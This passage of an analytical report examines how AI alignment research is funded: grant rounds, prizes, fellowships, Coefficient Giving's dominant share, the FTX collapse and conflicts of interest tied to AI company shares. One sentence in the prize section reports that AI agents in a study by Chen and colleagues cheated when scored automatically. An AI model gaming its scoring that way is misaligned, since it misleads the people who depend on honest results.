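It judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. The Institute's staff helped these applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 winners were announced in February 2026.

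| Stage | Projects | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 800+ | – |
| Shortlisted | 101 | about 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% |

By then more funders had joined, and the total had reached £27 million, though Resolution puts it at £30 million. The average is £450,000 per project, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million. At $300,000 per researcher per year, the total would pay for about 120 person-years, and more at ordinary academic salaries. The total is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving granted to Resolution alone.

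Three of the projects give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives. They want to know, for example, whether deciding what an AI system remembers or forgets could shape its behaviour in ways that wouldn't work on people.
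- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training. Current procedures can end at many different solutions, and nobody can predict which. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, which might make the outcome easier to predict and steer.

It is hard to think of one discovery that would make all three fail, and a research portfolio needs that independence. Few grantmakers would have found all of these people through their own contacts. The money came from many sources, including the British, Canadian and Australian governments, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. AI companies are therefore helping to pay for research that could count against their own methods, but the Institute ran the selection.

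If each of the roughly 740 rejected teams spent three working days on its application, together they spent about ten person-years. Some may have gained a research plan they could use elsewhere, but the Institute can't have given them much feedback in a week.

A bigger weakness is the lack of continuity. The February announcement promised that a new round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects other academic grants. Several of the people who ran the project left for Resolution in June, but it is unclear whether this is the reason. The Institute had also offered each team an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with, and it now has fewer of them.

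This matters because many of the recipients come from other fields. Myers found that the effect of a targeted grant on what scientists study fades within four or five years. An economist who does one good alignment project but doesn't get a second grant will probably go back to economics. It is too early to compare the results with those of a large organisation, but the Institute could publish how many of the 60 teams are still working on alignment in 2028, which would be easier to measure than the quality of their ideas.

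### Paying for results instead of people

Open calls and expert grantmakers are both limited by staff time, since every grant takes some. This limit became more pressing in 2026, as Anthropic's staff prepared to give away part of their new wealth. The field has 30 to 60 grantmakers, so ten times as much money would require ten times as many staff or grants ten times as large, or much of it would go unspent. Some people therefore argue that the amount of grantmaking depends on the number of staff, not the amount of money, and that hiring more grantmakers only postpones the problem.

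They would rather have funders name a result and pay whoever achieves it. A $100 million prize takes little more work to announce than a $10 million one, and the funder needn't know in advance who might win. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry people to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams together spent over $100 million before one won in 2004. Funders can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if manufacturers could supply them, and manufacturers later supplied the vaccines.

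A prize for research is harder to judge than a prize for reaching space, which anyone can verify. *New Science's Report on the NSF* (Faherty, 2026) finds no widely accepted and rigorous way to measure the quality of scientific output. Judging is especially hard in alignment, because a method could win the prize by working on every model available today but would fail on a superintelligent one. Automatic scoring would also invite cheating, as it did among Chen and colleagues' AI agents.

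A panel can judge what a machine can't, but it takes staff time, and someone at ARC had to read all 197 proposals. Standard terms are a more modest way to save time. The start-up investor Y Combinator offers every company it accepts the same $500,000 deal and decides in large batches, so its partners don't negotiate each deal. A safety funder could offer the same grant to every small project it accepts, but it would still have to decide which projects to accept.

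Payment for results suits some alignment work. A funder could pay for a computer-checked proof of a stated theorem, for finding a goal that another team has hidden in a model, or for repeating an influential experiment. Replications look like the best place to start, because the field has few of them and a reviewer can approve the procedure beforehand. Ten replications at $50,000 each would cost $500,000. The payment should be the same whether or not the original result holds up, so that researchers have no financial reason to favour either outcome.

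Funders still have to pay people to work on the deeper problems before knowing what they will find. More money will therefore mean larger grants to organisations that can choose their own projects, whether or not anyone thinks that is the best way to divide it.

### Where the trainees go

Fellowships also divide the field's resources among approaches, though nobody sets a budget for each one. A newcomer who spends three months on interpretability learns its tools, meets its researchers and is likely to look for a job in it. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) treats each fellowship project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. Garg collected the publicly listed projects and mentors from MATS, Pivotal, AI Safety Camp and SPAR, and labelled them by research theme. SPAR is a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers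 with mentors.

Such lists show what mentors offer, which isn't quite the same as what fellows do, because one project may take five people and another none. Many projects also belong under several headings. Among the 137 projects that SPAR listed for spring 2026, one at Berkeley looks for internal signs of deception in a model and tries to stop harmful behaviour before it starts. Its labels are alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so a count of labels would include it three times. Another project is about screening orders for synthetic DNA, which isn't alignment research even under the broad definition.

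The clearest sign of crowding comes from the MATS programme, which decided after reviewing an early cohort to shift its research "away from such a large interpretability dominance". It also planned to support mentors in governance and to set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. The choice of mentors largely determines which approaches fellows work on, since a fellow can't easily join an approach that nobody is teaching.

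Crowding of this kind could do lasting harm. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists exploring unknown territory and found that those who followed others' discoveries did worse than those who searched alone. Scientists who deliberately avoided what others had tried did best. J. McKenzie Alexander and colleagues later found errors in the work and showed that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy, so sending every trainee into a new area would be a mistake. Beginners also have a good reason to follow others, since they need a supervisor who knows the subject.

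Mistakes in placing trainees take a long time to correct. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026 through 323 events, finds that a direction rarely gains money and researchers' attention at the same time, and that the gap is often years. A funder who decides in 2028 that a neglected theory matters may find almost nobody trained to work on it.

Reserving fellowship places for neglected approaches would help only if there were people to teach the fellows. Twenty theorists who each took two fellows a year could train 40, about 2% of the fellows expected in 2026. That would still be a large number of newcomers for such a small field. The theorists would need money for research managers before they could take on these fellows.

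## Depending on one main funder

Theorists who need money for research managers will probably ask Coefficient Giving, as will most other alignment researchers outside the AI companies. It began as a way to give away the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made from co-founding Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, still provide most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures.

More than $200 million of the $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to the annual letter by its chief executive, Alexander Berger. That doesn't make much difference to AI safety, since The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* reports that outside donors had given mostly to global health. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* projected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone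 in 2026.

### Coefficient's share of the money

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, puts the 2025 figure at $400 million and estimates what other funders give:

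| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Smaller funders together | $15–30 million | $50–65 million |
| **Coefficient's share** | **72–74%** | **56%** |

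Coefficient's own lower figure for 2025 would still give it about 70% of the total. The 2026 share is less certain. The bulletin estimated Longview's $350 million by doubling what Longview gave in the first half of the year, and based the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million on about $130 million in grants announced so far. If neither gave anything more, Coefficient's share would be about two thirds. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give to one another. So Coefficient clearly supplied well over half the money in 2025, and probably more than half in 2026.

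Coefficient commits the $1 billion in a year, but recipients will spend much of it later. Three recent grants make up nearly 30% of it: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

### What a dominant funder does well

Coefficient can move very quickly. Twelve days after first speaking to the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. That saves applicants months of waiting, but it leaves fewer people to catch a mistake.

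Large commitments let organisations plan. Epoch can hire people for three years without asking for money again, and few of the other funders could have made a grant as large as Resolution's. A dominant funder can also see most of the field. If fellowships are producing more graduates than employers can supervise, the funder can pay for managers instead of more fellowships. Five smaller funders might each notice the same shortage and wait for someone else to fix it. Coefficient has also launched Project Tailwind to find founders for new organisations.

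### What it overlooks

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that the field's funding was concentrated in Coefficient and Good Ventures, and asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example, it said that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, but Coefficient was slow to act on this and had to catch up. In the meantime, a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, paid for some of that work.

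Other gaps are deliberate. Todd listed several in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, including most agent foundations research, which Coefficient had judged not good enough to fund. The five theorists who later joined Resolution now work largely on Coefficient's money. The change is welcome for them, but both times one funder's opinion decided whether a large part of a tiny speciality had much support.

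Applicants also adapt to a dominant funder. If only one organisation is likely to pay for your research, you will naturally study what it likes. The funder then receives proposals that agree with its views and can't tell how many researchers would rather have proposed something else.

Outright pretence is a cruder version of the problem. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes an April 2022 post, *The Vultures Are Circling*, which described people boasting online that they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause. The evidence was anecdotal, and the main attraction was plentiful money, so having more funders wouldn't necessarily have helped. A commenter suggested asking applicants to show useful, original work on the cause. That would deter pretenders but favour applicants who can afford to work unpaid first.

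### Molecular biology and the Rockefeller Foundation

Molecular biology also developed with one very large private funder. In 1932 the mathematician Warren Weaver took charge of natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation and began funding work that applied the methods of physics and chemistry to biology. He introduced the name "molecular biology" in a 1938 report. According to Lily Kay's *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), the foundation spent about $25 million on the programme in the United States between 1932 and 1959, a little under $1 million a year.

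The money paid for fellowships and for instruments that university departments could rarely afford, such as ultracentrifuges, which separate large molecules by spinning them. Weaver supported the chemist Linus Pauling in California and Max Perutz's early work on proteins in Cambridge. Most scientists who won Nobel Prizes for work on the molecular biology of the gene between 1954 and 1965 had received Rockefeller money at some point.

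Historians disagree about how much credit the foundation deserves. Robert Kohler, in *The Management of Science* (1976), saw Weaver as an effective manager who helped create a discipline. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation had mostly moved physicists' instruments into biology, and had failed to back a group of Cambridge theorists with more original ideas about living things. Kay thought the foundation had shaped the field's aims as well as its methods, and didn't need to give orders because its officers and leading grantees wanted much the same things.

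This is hard to settle, because a funder that picks promising people will have successful grantees even if its money adds little. But one of Kay's points bears directly on alignment. For years the foundation and many of its grantees concentrated on proteins, which most biologists thought genes were made of. Genes turned out to be made of DNA. The work on proteins was still valuable. The foundation didn't cause the mistake, since most biologists elsewhere made it too, but it wasn't well placed to correct it.

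Dependence on Rockefeller didn't last. After the Second World War, governments began to spend far more on biology than any foundation could. Britain's Medical Research Council was the main funder of the Cambridge unit where James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953.

Luke Muehlhauser looked at a wider range of fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), including bioethics, geriatrics, the American conservative legal movement, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. He found that people had tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as funding conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. A few rich donors could make a large difference. The John M. Olin Foundation, for example, spent heavily on law and economics programmes at leading American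 universities.

Money wasn't always enough. Foundations have supported geriatrics in the United States for decades, but the field still struggles to attract doctors, who can earn more in other specialities. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology stayed small partly because their early advocates were on bad terms with scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, and chose only a handful of cases, so his study is more useful for suggesting what can go wrong than for estimating how often a dominant funder succeeds. None of these cases is a strong argument against having a dominant funder. They suggest that such a funder can start a field, but that the field should find other support before the funder's mistakes do too much harm.

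### When FTX collapsed

Alignment research has already lost a large funder. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund. They hoped to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion, and AI safety was one of the fund's main areas. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

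People who had left jobs or hired staff because of a promised grant had to find the money elsewhere. Those who had received money couldn't be sure of keeping it, because American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's managers try to recover some payments made before the collapse. ARC said it would return a $1.25 million grant, which it thought morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and in 2023 FTX's new managers went to court for information about the payments. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back about $27 million.

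The direct loss to AI safety was smaller than the fund's ambitions suggest. A commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* estimated that the fund had awarded only $150–200 million in total, some of it to bioscience firms unrelated to the field. But researchers who had never received FTX money suffered too, because they now had to compete with its former grantees for the remaining funding. Open Philanthropy invited those grantees to apply for help, but it also paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how much stricter to be. Its backers were also poorer, because Meta's share price fell by more than 60% in 2022.

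The FTX Future Fund briefly made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Its collapse left the field more dependent than before, with extra people to support. So a second funder makes researchers safer only if it actually has the money and they don't expand on promised funding alone. The collapse also shows how much an established main funder can help in an emergency, but nobody in the field could do the same for Coefficient's grantees if it stopped funding them. To replace its 2025 grants, the other funders would have had to give nearly four times as much as they did.

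### Money promised and money paid

AI is now another source of new wealth. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees have also become rich. About half of them take part in a scheme in which the company matches donations of shares, at a rate of three to one for some early employees.

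Little of this money can reach charities yet, because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has begun to give more, but its grants are still tiny compared with its holdings.

| Source | Held or promised | Paid out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price | No public total |
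| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, worth about $75 billion at the offer price | Nothing when Anthropic announced the plan in October 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025; $25 billion promised for health and AI resilience, with no deadline | $7.6 million in 2024; about $41 million in 2025; hundreds of millions in 2026 |

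The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025, EconoTimes reported in 2026. The foundation's grants in 2025 came to about 0.02% of that amount. In December 2026 the Chinese business site TMTPost reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars.

Much of the money will go to other causes. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers biological threats and young people's safety as well as the safety of models. The foundation does have some history of funding alignment, as even its small 2024 budget included $950,000 for superalignment research at Berkeley. Anthropic says its fund might help people whose jobs AI affects, and that AI safety research will mostly stay inside the company (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).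 The fund also needs shareholders' approval, and it won't be an independent charity because Anthropic will own it. Its governance is still undecided, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit*.

According to a widely quoted estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, wealth from the two companies could add $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Giving 1% of that to AI safety would increase the field's expected 2026 funding by about a fifth, and giving 5% would double it. Nobody knows which share is closer to what will happen, because thousands of people haven't yet decided what to do with their money.

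### If AI shares fall

Ransohoff's $37 billion assumes that donors hold $370 billion and give away 10% a year. If the shares lost half their value, the same 10% would be $18.5 billion. The value of the founders' pledge is equally dependent on the share price. When investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at about $38 billion. By November the pledge was worth three times as much. A 10% fall from the offer price would reduce it by $11.2 billion, six times the funding expected for the whole field in 2026.

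TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies just when checking them mattered more. That would be true if a serious accident caused the fall. If investors instead decided that they had paid too much, the budget would still shrink, but companies would also have less to spend on larger models, which might give safety researchers more time.

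Donors can weaken the link by selling their shares and investing elsewhere, though company founders are often reluctant to sell. Good Ventures' Facebook fortune has some of the same problem, since Meta is also an AI company. But it doesn't depend on Anthropic or OpenAI, and Good Ventures has had years to diversify.

### Does the money favour the companies?

A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares has a financial reason to avoid funding research that would harm the company. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* compares this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs. It argues that this arrangement is unsound even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, because the institute becomes less able to report that a drug doesn't work. A 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, supports the medical half of the comparison, finding that studies sponsored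 by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies. But a manufacturer can often help design the trial it pays for, while an Anthropic engineer who donates to a nonprofit usually has no say in how its research is designed.

A likelier problem for alignment research is that donors sincerely share their employer's opinions. Someone who has spent five years improving Anthropic's methods may see little point in paying a theorist to prove that those methods will fail. Transformer expects the new money to go to evaluations, alignment research and practical governance, and not to groups that want to stop AI development. The head of one such group, PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone isn't evidence of that, since Coefficient turns down many proposals.

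The most public dispute so far is about METR. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helped fund the nonprofits that support METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic in 2021. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna says they moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Moskovitz replied to Bass that the couple get no personal benefit from the shares, and Berger said the shares didn't go to Coefficient.

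Giving the shares away removes the couple's chance of personal profit, but the nonprofit that holds them will still have more to give if Anthropic does well. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, worth up to $12 billion at the offer price. If a damning METR report lowered Anthropic's value by a tenth, the nonprofit could lose up to $1.2 billion. There is no evidence that this has influenced METR, whose staff would gain nothing directly from a higher share price. METR accepts free use of the companies' models for testing, but it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Other nonprofits are less strict. Epoch accepts money from AI companies, and in March 2026 Transformer found no published policy on donations from AI company staff at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI.

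Personal ties matter as well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from the funder's grants, and aims to handle such conflicts openly. The OpenAI Foundation is even more closely tied to the company its money comes from, since it can appoint OpenAI's board. The foundation says that Paul Christiano joined its own board in September 2026, so at least one member is unlikely to assume that current alignment methods will be enough.

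### Coefficient's answer

In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient is Anthropic's foundation, and he answered, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argued that philanthropy can pay for checks on AI before governments are ready to regulate, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. KSL quotes him as saying he doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the new giving.

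Coefficient has also invited other funders to join it, and says it can usually recommend grants to them that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. One reason is that many organisations want only a minority of their money from a single source. Suppose a nonprofit needs $10 million, won't take more than half its income from Coefficient, and has raised $3 million elsewhere. Coefficient can give it only $3 million. If another donor gives $1 million, Coefficient can give $1 million more, so the nonprofit gains $2 million.

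This is a good answer to the complaint that one organisation has too much of the money, but a weaker one to the complaint that it makes too many of the decisions. Coefficient already advises more than 20 donors on AI safety, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz always meant Coefficient's research to be available to other donors. If three new donors each gave $300 million a year and all followed Coefficient's advice, its share of the money would fall from 56% to 37%, but it would choose where 71% goes.

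### Possible remedies

New donors would do more for independence if they hired grantmakers who don't share Coefficient's advisers or its view of which risks matter most. Good grantmakers are scarce, and any hired from Coefficient would bring its opinions with them. Donors could instead hire people who have funded mathematics, engineering or public health, though they would need time to learn the field. These grantmakers would make mistakes that Coefficient wouldn't, but they may also fund good research that it would reject.

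Binding pledges would make the money more certain. A founder who promises to give away 80% of their shares can change their mind until they transfer the shares to a charity. The charity could still leave the money unspent for decades, so the agreement should require it to pay out a minimum amount each year. If the pledge is in shares, grantees would also receive less if the share price fell. Promising a fixed sum in dollars would protect them better, provided the donor sets aside enough safe investments to cover it.

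Donors who prefer to give a percentage of their wealth could base it on a three-year average. Suppose a nonprofit with a $10 million budget gets $6 million from a donor whose shares then halve in value and stay there. Without averaging, its budget falls to $7 million in the first year. With averaging, it falls to $9 million, then $8 million and then $7 million, which gives the nonprofit two more years to find other support.

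Grantees can also protect themselves. Commenters under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested that grantees disclose and limit how much of their money comes from people with a large stake in AI companies. The most sensitive organisations could refuse such money, or accept it only in long grants that the donor can't easily cut off after an unwelcome finding. Evaluators need these rules most, while a theorist whose work has little effect on any company's reputation can accept the same money with less risk.

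Public funding would stop the choice of research from depending on private wealth, but there is very little of it. The UK's Alignment Project, partly funded by companies, has about $34 million, or about 2% of what private funders expect to give in 2026. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its contribution wouldn't influence which projects the fund selected. Other companies could pay into public funds on the same terms.

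Governments have their own blind spots and can lose interest after an election or a budget cut. Berger also told Smith that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff. But a ten-year public fund with its own reviewers and money from several countries would be unlikely to fail at the same time as Coefficient or to reject all the same proposals.
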